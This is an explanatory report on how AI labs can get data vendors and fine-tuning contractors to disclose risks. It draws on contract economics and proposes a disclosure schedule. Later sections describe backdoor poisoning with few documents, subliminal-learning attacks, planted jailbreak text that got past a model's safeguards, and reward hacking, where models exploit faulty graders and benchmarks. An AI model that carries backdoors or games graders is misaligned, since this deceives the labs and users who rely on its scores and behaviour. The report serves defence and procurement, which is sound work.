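# Getting data vendors and fine-tuning contractors to disclose the risks of what they supply

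## What AI labs buy from outside, and what the sellers know

AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop large general-purpose models, buy some of their data, practice tasks and training work from outside firms. These suppliers often know things about their products that the lab cannot easily see, such as where the material came from, who made it and which checks were skipped. Some of these facts affect safety. A practice task with a faulty grader, for example, can reward a model for cheating. Getting suppliers to disclose such facts is a problem of private information, which economists have studied since the 1970s in markets for used cars, insurance and labour. Very little published work applies that theory to AI labs' suppliers, and most evidence on what makes a supplier candid comes from other industries.

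### What labs buy, and from whom

A data vendor sells a lab training data, labels, expert feedback or training environments. A fine-tuning contractor trains a model further for the lab and returns the changed model. A component is the dataset, environment or fine-tuned model that the lab receives. A risk property is a fact about a component that changes how likely the component is to cause harm in or through the trained model.

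Professionals produce much of the data now on sale by writing hard problems, explaining the solutions and grading a model's answers. Recruiters offer a civil rights attorney up to $400 an hour for this work, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg. Mercor, one of the largest vendors, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026. About 91 per cent of that came from developers of foundation models, and the company pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, citing The Information. Two competitors, Handshake and micro1, have reached annualised gross revenue of more than $1 billion and about $500 million respectively, according to Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch. Because contractors do so much of the work, a vendor's own staff may not know how a given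 answer was produced.

Labs train models by reward in reinforcement learning (RL) environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic graders. In a typical one, the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates on a copy of Airbnb's website, and the grader checks its answer. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, collected information from 18 people at environment start-ups and labs. Their sources put the price of a single task at $200 to $2,000, a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack at around $300,000, and many contracts at six or seven figures a quarter. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) counts more than 35 firms in the business, almost all with fewer than 20 employees and no more than three customers. The big data vendors are also entering the business. Mercor bought Deeptune, an environment maker,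 in July 2026 (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). A firm of 20 people can hardly compensate a lab for a serious defect, which limits the penalties any contract can impose on it.

There is much less public evidence on outsourced fine-tuning. Kyle Corbitt, founder of the fine-tuning company OpenPipe, explains in The Cognitive Revolution's *The RL Fine-Tuning Playbook* (2026) how custom training can improve open models, which anyone may download and modify. Mercor reports that its specialists prepared 1,928 tasks for further training of an open Qwen model, whose first-attempt success rate on 480 separate tasks then rose from about 16 to 27 per cent. Neither example involves a leading lab handing its own model to a contractor. A lab that does this has more difficulty checking the result than a buyer of data, because a person can read samples of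 a dataset but not a model's numerical weights.

### Sales to Chinese labs

Many vendors serve several labs and tend to keep their customer lists private. In November 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, reported that American vendors sell roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data to Chinese labs, and named nine companies that do so. Forbes had published the estimate earlier. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), two entrepreneurs told Forbes that they got the figure from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It is a yearly figure for the six largest Chinese labs and covers all kinds of data labelling, with no separate amount for RL environments. Other outlets have repeated the number from Forbes, so their reports don't independently confirm it.

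The figures available for individual vendors account for less than a fifth of the estimate. Chinese labs bring AfterQuery at least $50 million in recurring revenue and made up about 2 per cent of Mercor's second-quarter revenue, when Mercor's annual rate had reached $2 billion, according to Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026), which relays Forbes. Two per cent of $2 billion is $40 million, so the two vendors together account for about $90 million a year. The rest would have to come from Surge AI, Turing and smaller firms, for which these accounts give no figures. On environments, ChinaTalk reviewed data indicating that Mercor sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba, while Kourabi and Patel say only that they believe Surge supplies the Chinese labs Moonshot and Z.ai. There is good reason to think the trade exists, but the estimate of its size is second-hand.

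For an American lab that buys from the same vendors, this is partly a contract issue. Barber and Denain found that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. Inc. Russia reports that micro1 earns gross margins of 80 to 90 per cent on ready-made data, which it can sell to several clients. A vendor that has promised exclusivity could therefore make a large profit by secretly selling the same data again. Shared components also matter for safety, because a flaw in a dataset sold to five labs can end up in the models of all five.

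### What each side knows

Suppliers know more than the lab about where a component came from. ChinaTalk describes vendors spending huge sums on companies' code repositories, which they turn into coding tasks. The vendor knows whose code it was and on what terms it was acquired, but the lab sees only the tasks. Kourabi and Patel report that environment firms hire overseas developers to copy websites, so the lab may not know who wrote that software either. Shortcuts are even harder for the lab to detect. In Barber and Denain's interviews, one researcher asked how a manager can make sure that contractors are "not just using LLMs", that is, passing off a language model's output as expert work. Another complained of buggy website copies made by people who let a model write the code.

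The lab knows better than the seller what a component does for its model. One founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that it would be hard to say how much customers used the product for RL and how much to generate worked examples. *Selling Training Data* (Huang, Zhao and Zhong, 2024) builds a theory of data sales on a similar gap in knowledge. Only the buyer knows how well a model trained on its own data performs, and it decides how to combine that data with what it buys. In one example, two safety classifiers are each right 70 per cent of the time. One wrongly flags 20 of 100 safe responses and misses 40 of 100 harmful ones, while the other wrongly flags 16 and misses 44. The same extra dataset can be worth different amounts to the two owners, and the seller cannot tell which owner it is dealing with.

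He, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy*, go further. For pretraining data, the bulk material from which a model first learns, they argue that the buyer knows more about quality than the seller does. In their model a lab with computing power C can solve a share z of tasks, where

1 − z = (1 / (C + 1))^b

and b is the quality of the data. At C = 99, data with b = 0.5 leaves 10 per cent of tasks unsolved, and data with b = 0.25 leaves about 32 per cent. A lab can estimate b by training on the data at several scales, which a data holder without the computers cannot do. He and colleagues assume in their main model that the lab sees b perfectly. If it can also make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it pays every seller bare cost, whatever the quality.

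But quality here means training value, and a component with high training value can still be dangerous. A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present. It may not change b at all, because ordinary test questions do not contain the trigger. A scaling experiment also does not show whether the people who wrote a text agreed to its sale. Some risks even make data look more useful. If a dataset contains the answers to a test, the model will score better on that test. So the supplier can know more about risk even when the lab knows more about quality. The pricing result may make this problem worse, since a vendor that earns no more than its cost saves money by dropping every check the lab cannot observe.

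### Hidden risk and hidden care

A lab may not know about flaws a component already has when the parties sign, such as stolen text in a dataset or a loophole in a grader. This hidden risk leads to what economists call adverse selection. The lab also may not see how much care the supplier chooses to take, such as how many samples it reviews or whether it vets a subcontractor. Economists call the problem that results from this hidden care moral hazard.

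*Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) gives a simple model of AI agents that hire themselves out as workers, and its structure also fits a data vendor. The worker has a type θ and takes an action a, and the client observes neither. The client sees only the value of the job, Z(θ, a), which also depends on chance, so the payment p can depend only on Z. The worker earns p(Z) − c(θ, a), where c is the cost of the action, and the client keeps Z − p(Z). For a vendor, θ would stand for the state of the component and a for the care the vendor takes.

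Buyers of AI training data and fine-tuning services may not see a risk in what they bought for a long time, if ever. For example, a backdoor does no visible damage if nobody types its trigger, so the vendor is paid the same as a competitor whose product has no backdoor.

The same defect can exist before a contract is signed or arise afterward. Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the task. In one case they describe, a model can find the fix for a software bug by looking up later versions of the code. A vendor may have bought the flawed environment from a subcontractor before signing, and asking about it then can reveal the flaw, provided the vendor knows of it. But the vendor may also skip the many rounds of testing that a sound grader needs after the contract is signed. Questions at signing can't reveal that later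 omission, so only terms that make the testing worthwhile for the vendor will help.

### Four kinds of supplier

Suppliers also differ in why they leave things out. An honest supplier knows the risks of what it sells and will state them if the lab asks clearly and the answer does not take too much work to prepare. A careless supplier does not know the risks, so its false statements are sincere. A penalty that covers only known falsehoods does not apply to it, and even gives it a reason not to check.

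A supplier that conceals a risk for profit has looked for the risk and concluded that it will make more money by staying silent. It weighs the money it would lose by telling the truth against the chance and cost of being found out. Contract economics is most useful in this case because a lab can change how much the supplier stands to gain or lose.

The saboteur wants the defect to reach the model. Money may not dissuade it, since a working backdoor can be worth far more than the contract price to a hostile state or a competitor. It will sign whatever a safe supplier would sign and treat any penalty as an expense. Payment could still sway some saboteurs. An employee who took a bribe, for example, could have been offered more by somebody else. ARI (2025), in a white paper on the data annotation industry, warns that foreign investment in American annotation firms could give competitors access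 to specialised datasets and labs' trade secrets. ARI's warning is about theft, but a person with that access might also be able to plant a defect. An honest vendor may also have a hostile worker or an intruder in its systems. The March 2026 breach at Mercor, which Kannegieter describes in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, makes this easy to imagine.

### Lemons, warranties and silence

Akerlof's 1970 paper on the market for "lemons", American slang for bad cars, explains how good products can be driven out of a market when buyers know less than sellers about quality. Suppose that half the used cars on offer are sound and half are lemons. A sound car is worth $10,000 to a buyer and $8,000 to its owner; a lemon is worth $4,000 to a buyer and $3,000 to its owner. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average, $7,000. Owners of sound cars refuse to sell at that price, buyers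 conclude that only lemons remain, and the price falls to $4,000 or less. Careful data vendors could be driven out in the same way if labs paid one price for careful and careless work, because careful work costs more to produce.

The owner of a sound car can still make the sale by offering a one-year warranty. Suppose a year's repairs cost $500 for a sound car and $7,000 for a lemon. If the car sells for $10,000 with the warranty, the owner of a sound car keeps $9,500. The owner of a lemon would keep $3,000, less than the $4,000 the car would fetch if sold openly as a lemon, and so does not offer the warranty. Spence analysed this behaviour, called signalling, in 1973. The informed side moves first and does something that would leave it worse off if its product were bad.

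In screening, the uninformed side moves first. A dealer might offer every owner a choice between $3,500 in cash with no conditions and $9,500 on condition that the owner pays for the first year's repairs. After repairs, the second offer leaves the owner of a sound car with $9,000 and the owner of a lemon with $2,500, so only the owner of the lemon takes the cash, and the dealer learns the car's condition from the choice. A contract menu would apply this to AI suppliers by offering two or more contracts together, so that the supplier's choice reveals its risk.

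A vendor's unverified statements tell a lab less. According to Inc. Russia, the founder of micro1 has said on the social network X that his company does not sell data to Chinese developers. That may well be true, but a vendor that did sell there could post the same sentence, so a lab that cannot check it learns little. Economists call it pooling when safe and risky suppliers make the same statements and nobody can tell them apart. Crawford and Sobel showed in 1982 that unverifiable statements can inform a listener only to the extent that the speaker's and listener's interests overlap. A vendor and a lab both benefit from fixing a bug that would spoil the next order, for instance, but their interests overlap less when the truth would lower the price.

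Milgrom's 1981 paper deals with sellers who can prove what they say. Imagine four cars worth $10,000, $8,000, $6,000 and $4,000, each with an inspection report that the owner can show or withhold but cannot forge. If buyers paid the average of $7,000 for a car without a report, the owners of the two best cars would show their reports. The other two cars would then be worth $5,000 on average, so the owner of the $6,000 car would show its report too. That leaves only the $4,000 car without a report, so buyers are right to assume the worst of a seller who discloses nothing. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists unverifiable talk and provable disclosure among the tools for studying what AI models will reveal. The same tools apply to the firms that supply AI labs.

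The argument about silence holds only if the buyer knows that the seller has the proof and can easily show it. A small vendor that never recorded where its subcontractor found the text cannot prove that the origin is clean, even if it is. Vendors may also have other motives for silence. Some of the vendors that Forbes asked about Chinese customers said that they do not publish clients' identities, according to Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*. A vendor with no Chinese customers might keep to that rule for the sake of its American ones, so a lab can infer little from its refusal. The lab can infer a good deal more if a vendor refuses to show, in confidence, a work log that it is known to keep.

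## Deciding what a supplier must state

A lab that buys a dataset may worry that some of the text is stolen, or that a faulty grader will teach its model to cheat. A supplier can address these concerns in a signed disclosure only if they are written as statements that are either true or false. A disclosure schedule is a list of such statements about a component's risk properties.

### From a worry to a statement

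A vendor can answer yes to "Is your data ethically sourced?" on almost any understanding of "ethically". The lab could instead ask the vendor to sign this statement: "For each source on the attached list, the supplier holds a written licence or consent from whoever made the material, except for ___ records." The statement is false if the vendor leaves even one unlicensed book out of the count.

"Have you tested the environment for reward hacking?" has the same weakness, because a supplier could say yes after an afternoon's look. The lab could instead ask the supplier to confirm a specific statement: "The supplier ran [named model] 50 times on every task, a person read each run that earned full marks, and the attached log describes each of those runs in which the model did not do the task." The lab then learns how hard the supplier looked as well as what it found. An empty log still doesn't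 prove that the grader is sound, because the environment could have exploits that nobody discovered.

Governments have run into similar problems with laws that make AI developers publish facts about their training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) groups the failures of these laws into three fallacies. One is a specification gap, where the required facts cannot serve the law's purpose. California's AB 2013, for example, makes developers state whether their datasets include personal information. Someone who wants to know whether a model was trained on her own data cannot find that out from a general yes. She would need membership access, the paper's term for the ability to ask whether a particular item is in the data. Even then, the parties must agree on what counts as a match, because a search for identical strings misses reworded or translated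 passages.

Unlike the public, a lab receives the whole dataset and can search it. It lacks the paperwork behind the data, such as licences and consent forms, so it should ask the supplier about those first.

Shen and colleagues illustrate the second fallacy, the enforcement gap, with American food labels. The Food and Drug Administration found in random samples in 1994 that 48 per cent of products had labels that misstated their vitamin A and C content. Yet it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels between 1998 and 2008. A private contract has an advantage because the buyer harmed by a false statement can also enforce the contract.

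Accurate information may still change nobody's behaviour, which is the third fallacy, the impact gap. After American law required food makers to declare sesame, more of them listed it as an ingredient, because over-reporting carried less risk of a penalty than leaving it out. A data vendor could similarly protect itself by writing "may contain unlicensed material" next to every source. Asking for a number discourages this, because exaggerating the number makes the vendor's product look worse.

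### How vendors answer open questions

Vendors that sell AI systems to American local governments already fill in a disclosure form called the FactSheet. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public bodies, wrote its 23 open-ended questions. In *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues examined 39 FactSheets completed by October 2025 and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies. Two reviewers scored each answer from one to three on a scale published by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group. The scores measure how much relevant information an answer contains, not whether it is true.

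On training data, 22 of the 39 forms received the lowest score, ten the middle score and seven the highest. One vendor described its data as "collected with proprietary methods", and another mentioned "tens of thousands of images" without describing them. Such answers may well be accurate, but a reader could hardly ever prove them wrong. Results were similar on testing, where 21 forms reported no performance figures, although 18 of them mentioned some way of measuring performance. Vendors wrote more freely about what their products were for, and 16 forms received the highest score on that topic.

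One reason is that the coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable registry, and vendors used them to advertise. Vendors also named two obstacles to fuller answers. They feared that competitors would obtain their trade secrets through public-records requests for the forms, and one called its methods "our edge". Many also build on another company's model and cannot see what that company trained it on. Kuehnert and colleagues describe vendors as unable, rather than unwilling, to disclose this training information.

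These vendors sell finished systems to cities, so their scores don't show how candid AI labs' suppliers are. A contract between two private companies is not open to public-records requests, and a vendor has less reason to write advertising copy in a confidential form. But the problem of upstream models also applies to labs' suppliers, because a vendor that generates synthetic data with another firm's model does not know what went into that model either. The interviews also support giving suppliers a chance to revise their answers. One official recalled that a vendor answered as well as it could because it knew the request "wasn't a 'gotcha'".

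False answers from suppliers are a bigger problem than vague ones. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose companies use AI in their main business. Four of them, all in IT infrastructure or cyber security, were concerned that data vendors misrepresent consent. Interviewees said that vendors claim to have originated data they got from someone else. They also said that a buyer can't tell whether a vendor has mixed records with and without consent and sold the mixture as fully compliant with European privacy law. The researchers recruited the 15 from their own networks, so the interviews can't show how common this is. But they are a reason to ask for each source's consent records as they stood before the vendor merged the data, because a single statement about the finished dataset would hide any mixing.

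### A disclosure schedule

The schedule below is a proposal, and no lab is known to use it. It turns the risks of data, environments and fine-tuned models into twelve statements. A supplier would sign only those that apply to its component. The right-hand column separates what the supplier already knows, what it could find out by spending time or money, and what it cannot know.

| Subject | Statement to sign | What the supplier can know |
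|---|---|---|
| Sources | The attached list names every source of the material and the terms on which the supplier obtained it. | Knows this for material it collected itself; can trace bought-in material at a cost. |
| Consent | For each source, the list gives the number of records without a written licence or consent. | Can count them at a cost; cannot know of a well-forged consent form. |
| Subcontractors | The attached list names every firm or platform that provided workers, text or code. | Knows the firms it hired; can find out at a cost whom they hired. |
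| Workers' use of AI | The supplier checked ___ of ___ items for AI-written answers, by the attached method, and found ___. | Knows its rules and checks; can check more at a cost; cannot know every case. |
| Synthetic data | [Named model and version] generated ___ per cent of the records. | Knows this for data it generated; can ask its own sellers about the rest at a cost. |
| Test overlap | The supplier compared every item with the listed test sets, by the attached method, and removed all matches. | Can do this for public tests at a cost; cannot do it for tests the lab keeps private. |
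| Ways to cheat the grader | The attached log describes every way to earn reward without doing the task that the supplier knows of, and the testing it did. | Knows those it has found; can look for more at a cost; cannot know that none remain. |
| Network access | During a run, the environment can reach only the listed addresses. | Knows the intended settings; can test them at a small cost. |
| Base model | Fine-tuning started from [named model, version and file code]. | Knows this; cannot know everything the base model's developer trained it on. |
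| Fine-tuning data | The attached list covers every dataset and reward signal that the supplier used on the model, at any stage. | Knows this if it kept records; can reconstruct lost records at a cost, if at all. |
| Other customers | The supplier has delivered all or part of this component to ___ other customers, ___ of them in [listed countries]. | Knows its own sales; cannot know of secret resale by a customer. |
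| Past incidents | Since [date], the supplier has had the listed security breaches, withdrawn deliveries and complaints about sources. | Knows those it detected; can investigate suspicions at a cost; cannot know of a breach that left no trace. |

A lab should let suppliers answer "not known" and ask them to name who might know. If it insisted on a flat promise that no contractor ever used a language model, a careful vendor would refuse to sign or would raise its price to cover the risk, and the lab would end up favouring a careless vendor that signed without thinking. A contract can instead limit some promises to what the supplier knows, although that creates other problems. The lab can also check the answers in some rows much better than in others.

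### Paying suppliers to find out

Many cells in the right-hand column are marked "at a cost". A vendor that traces the origin of old text pays for the work and may learn something that lowers the price of its product. If it never looks, it can truthfully say that it knows of no problem. Paying for the search can change this incentive in a way that a sterner request doesn't.

*Contracts for acquiring information* (Clark and Reggiani, 2021) studies a client who hires an expert but cannot see how carefully the expert searches or what the search finds. The client can tie pay only to what both sides can verify later. In the paper's example, an investor chooses between a safe asset worth 5 and a risky one worth 10 if prices rise and 0 if they fall. Prices fall with probability two thirds, so the risky asset is worth only 3.33 on average, and without advice the investor takes the safe one. An adviser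 who always knew which way prices would go would raise the investor's average payoff from 5 to 6.67.

Suppose the adviser can never be required to pay money, as may also be true of a small environment firm with few assets. The contract then pays a fraction α of the chosen asset's final value, minus an amount that depends only on whether prices rose or fell. That amount is set so that the lowest possible payment in either case is zero. In this example, the adviser earns 5α for the right recommendation and nothing for the wrong one. An adviser who does no research and always recommends the safe asset is right two thirds of the time and earns 3.33α on average. Perfect research raises this to 5α, so it is worthwhile only if it costs less than 1.67α. Clark and Reggiani's full solution adjusts the payments further when the zero minimum weakens the incentive.

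The same reasoning applies to a maker of RL environments, as an example with invented figures shows. One environment in three has an exploit, and testing, which costs the maker $3,000, always finds it. The lab pays $5,000 extra when the maker states that it knows of no exploit. A maker that does not test can truthfully make that statement and keep the whole $5,000. If it does test, it earns the extra payment only two times in three and averages $333 after the cost of testing, so the lab's payment gives it a reason not to test.

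The buyer could offer a reward for each environment in which the maker demonstrates an exploit. The reward would have to be at least $14,000 to make testing worthwhile. A test costs $3,000 and finds a flaw one time in three, so $9,000 of the reward covers testing. The other $5,000 replaces the extra payment that the maker loses by finding a flaw. But a reward that large could tempt a maker to plant exploits and then "discover" them. Payment by result also doesn't suit some facts, because the truth may never come out. A missing consent form, for example, may stay hidden as long as nobody complains.

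The lab can pay for the search itself in these cases. In *Contracting for Information* (Wang, 2026), the buyer pays according to which investigation the researcher carries out, whatever the result, but only the researcher knows how much the work costs. For example, one environment maker might be able to test a task for $20 and another for $30, and the lab cannot tell them apart. It offers both makers a choice between testing 200 tasks for $5,000 and testing 100 tasks for $3,000. The cheaper tester makes $1,000 either way, so it is willing to take the larger job. The other breaks even on the smaller job and would lose $1,000 on the larger one. Economists call the cheaper tester's $1,000 an information rent, the profit a buyer must leave a supplier so that it reveals what it knows.

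That profit also gives makers a reason to build better testing tools. If tools raise a maker's chance of being the cheaper tester from 30 to 70 per cent, the maker will pay at most 0.4 × $1,000 = $400 for them. Wang shows that with two possible cost levels, the buyer may encourage too little of this investment but never too much, because the buyer does not receive the whole gain. With three levels, the buyer may also encourage too much. These results assume that the buyer can verify which investigation took place. A lab would therefore need the test logs or the tracing records, and it should expect worse results if a supplier can fake them.

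Payment can't get a supplier to disclose facts it has no way to discover, such as the full training data of a closed model that generated its synthetic records. The lab can ask that model's developer for these facts, or treat them as unknown when it decides what the supplier's data is worth.

### Datasheets and bills of materials

Several existing forms cover parts of the schedule. Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in 2018 as standard documentation for datasets. A datasheet covers a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, cleaning and suitable uses, with room for consent and known errors. It has no questions about graders or an environment's network access because it was designed for datasets. It is also only as reliable as the person who fills it in, unless a contract penalizes false answers.

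A software bill of materials lists the parts of a program. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for a model's training datasets, their origin and their licences, according to *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025). They are not mainly meant to record performance or intended use, which developers describe in model cards published alongside their models. A lab could receive both documents and still not know how many exploits the vendor found in a grader or how many contractors pasted in a chatbot's answers.

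Official guidance has moved towards a common list. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for an AI bill of materials. SecurityWeek lists seven groups of information: metadata, models, key performance indicators, infrastructure, security properties, system-level properties and dataset properties. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, a model's entry describes how its developer produced the weights, and a dataset's entry records its identity and origin. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *US CISA G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), adds that the list covers how sensitive the data is and which earlier models a model descends from. These elements are useful for the schedule's rows on sources, base models and fine-tuning data, but none of the seven groups is specifically about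 graders, the people who wrote the data or the seller's other customers.

The AI list supplements the ordinary software list, which American and allied agencies updated in July 2026 in CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). An RL environment is software, so a lab can also ask for the ordinary list to learn which outside code a copied website uses.

In May 2025 the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) released guidance on AI data security, written with the US National Security Agency, the FBI and other bodies. The agencies also advise formal certification by data and model providers, along with hash checks, according to BABL AI's *NSA, CISA, and Allies Release Joint Guidance on Securing Data for AI*. CPO Magazine reports that they suggest using outside models only from providers that can formally certify the integrity of their data. A hash is a short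 code computed from a file, and if it matches on delivery, nobody has altered the file since the vendor computed it. A model would still pass the check if a contractor had planted a backdoor before then, and so would text that the vendor had no right to sell.

The Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) recommends applying existing security practices to AI data first and then looking for the risks they miss. A lab could take the same approach to supplier disclosures. It could use standard bills of materials to cover the sources, software and base model, and write its own disclosure requirements for workers' use of AI, exploits, other customers and past incidents.

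### Disclosure to a third party

Trade secrecy is an obstacle even when only the customer will read the disclosure. A lab that had the names of a vendor's contractors, for example, could try to hire them directly and save part of the vendor's margin. A vendor may also have promised other customers not to reveal that they buy from it.

One answer is for the supplier to disclose the details to someone other than the buyer. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) proposes that developers and data vendors above a certain size report their training datasets to a government auditor or an independent evaluator. The reports would go through a secure platform with strict protocols to protect commercial secrets. The proposal is for public oversight, not purchasing, but a lab and a vendor could agree on a private version. The vendor would show a reviewer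 its source list, subcontractors and customer contracts. The reviewer would tell the lab how many records lack a licence, or whether another customer has bought the same environment, without naming anyone.

The same reviewer could fill a gap in the schedule's row on test overlap. A lab doesn't want to show a vendor its private test questions, because the vendor might use them to write training data, and the vendor doesn't want to hand over a dataset before the lab pays. Both could give their material to the reviewer, who would report only the number of matches.

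A reviewer needs technical staff to read large datasets, and its collection of many vendors' data would be an attractive target for thieves. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that governments would have to build up this expertise, and a private reviewer would too. Confidentiality also doesn't help when a vendor lacks information about upstream developers' work, because the reviewer learns only what the vendor can show. An upstream developer could report directly to the reviewer and keep its secrets from both the vendor and the lab, but it would have little reason to do so for a vendor with 20 employees unless the lab or a regulator required it.

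## Finding out which statements can be checked

A signed disclosure schedule is more useful when the lab can test the statements in it. The lab needs to know each test's detection rate, the share of real defects that the test finds. Published studies rarely give this rate because researchers can't count the defects they missed. Measuring it usually means planting known defects and seeing how many the testers find. Suppliers' products are mostly private, so most of the evidence comes from public benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and from models that researchers built to study hidden behaviour.

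### Sampling a dataset

Random samples work well for common defects. Suppose a vendor states that it holds a licence for every record, but 1 per cent of the records have none. The lab picks 300 records at random and asks to see the licence for each. The chance that at least one licence is missing is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. If a paralegal on $80 an hour takes 15 minutes to check each licence, the test costs $6,000. A vendor that forges its licences could still pass.

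Data poisoning means adding records to a dataset so that a model trained on it learns something its developer does not want, such as a backdoor. It can take very few records. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere planted backdoors in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) using just 250 poisoned documents. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, yet planting the backdoor took no more poisoned documents. A large amount of clean data is therefore little protection. But this backdoor only made a model write gibberish when it was given a certain phrase, so the experiment does not show that 250 documents could plant something subtler in a leading lab's model.

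Imagine a dataset of 1,000,000 records, 250 of them poisoned. A person who reads 1,000 records at random will come across at least one of the 250 with probability

1 − (1 − 250/1,000,000)^1,000 ≈ 22 per cent.

Poisoned records may look ordinary, though. If the reader recognises only one in ten, the chance of finding any falls to about 2.5 per cent.

To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one poisoned record, a reader who recognises every one would have to read about 12,000 records, and a reader who recognises a tenth of them would have to read about 119,000. At an assumed $2 a record, that would cost $24,000 for the first reader and $238,000 for the second. If a perfect reader finds nothing bad in a sample of 1,000, the lab can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 3,000 of the million records are bad, which is 12 times the number in the example.

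A program can scan every record instead. Suppose a filter catches half of the poisoned records and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the clean ones. It would flag 125 poisoned records and about 10,000 clean ones, so a person would have to read about 80 flagged records for each poisoned one. Removing only half of the poisoned records could still help, because 100 documents did not reliably plant the backdoor in the 2025 experiment. But a saboteur expecting the filter could add more poisoned records to compensate.

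An honest vendor may not know that its data is poisoned. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text later let users get around the model's safeguards. A vendor that collected code from the same repositories could have passed the text on to its customers even if it had described its sources truthfully.

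### Data with nothing visibly wrong

Some harmful data contains nothing suspicious for a reader or filter to find. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a language model a trait, such as a liking for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also began to favour owls, although the lists never mentioned them. Lists from a model that had learned to behave badly likewise led a second model to give some harmful answers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations.

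The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different base models. So a lab has a good reason to ask which model wrote a vendor's synthetic data, as the disclosure schedule does, because data from a close relative of its own model carries more of this risk. But learning that the data came from an unrelated model is less reassuring in light of *Phantom Transfer*, a 2026 paper describing a poisoning attack, based on subliminal learning, that worked across different models. Filters did not stop the attack even when the defenders knew the method, and neither did having another model paraphrase every record. *Phantom Transfer* concludes that checking the data is not enough and labs should also examine the trained model.

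Overlap with test questions is much easier to find, at least for exact copies, because a program can compare every record with every question using little compute.

### Testing RL environments

A lab can run an environment before training on it and watch what a model does. Such testing may find many faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark created by the data vendor Scale AI. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 to be broken (27 per cent of all the tasks), while software engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 to be broken (34 per cent).

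Many tasks had tests so strict that they rejected correct solutions, which wastes training but does not reward cheating. Tests that let incomplete work pass are more dangerous. The engineers named them as the main problem in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, while the agents did so in only 4.1 per cent, the largest difference between the two groups. Agents may therefore be least reliable at finding the faults that matter most for safety.

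Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the audit can't show how many faults the filter missed. A lab can estimate that number by having two reviewers work separately on the same tasks. Suppose one finds 40 faults and the other finds 30, with 20 on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's faults, so the second reviewer's 30 are probably about half of all the faults, which puts the total at about 60. Together they found 50, so about ten faults remain that both missed. The estimate will be too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same kinds of fault.

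Careful review can cost as much as the task. If five engineers each spend an hour reviewing a task at $100 an hour, the lab pays $500 to check a task that may have cost as little as $200. But a bad task also wastes computing power. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by the training-environment company Mechanize that a lab spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during training.

### Looking for ways to cheat

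Testers can also tell a model to look for ways around the grader. Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Terminal Wrench* with 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks. After more than 40,000 attempts, about 21 per task, they confirmed exploits in 331 tasks (18 per cent). The true share is probably higher, because the attempts may have missed exploits in other tasks.

The number of attempts matters because a model may find an exploit only rarely. If it finds the exploit in a share p of its attempts, the chance of seeing it at least once in 50 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^50. This is 92 per cent when p is 5 per cent, but about 40 per cent when p is 1 per cent. Even a rare exploit can become common during training, because the grader rewards it and the model learns to repeat it.

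Another reason for labs to run new tasks many times is to see whether the tasks are too hard. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a model to succeed at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A person can read those few successes with little extra work. Reading them is most useful for the hardest tasks, where the model may have cheated in its only successful attempt.

Testers should also start again after every repair. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a program that audits benchmarks automatically. BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten well-known benchmarks and earned almost full marks on nine of them without solving a single task. After a coding agent repaired the flaws, almost all the original exploits stopped working. But when BenchJack searched the repaired benchmarks for new exploits, only four of the repairs had cut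 the share of exploitable tasks by more than half.

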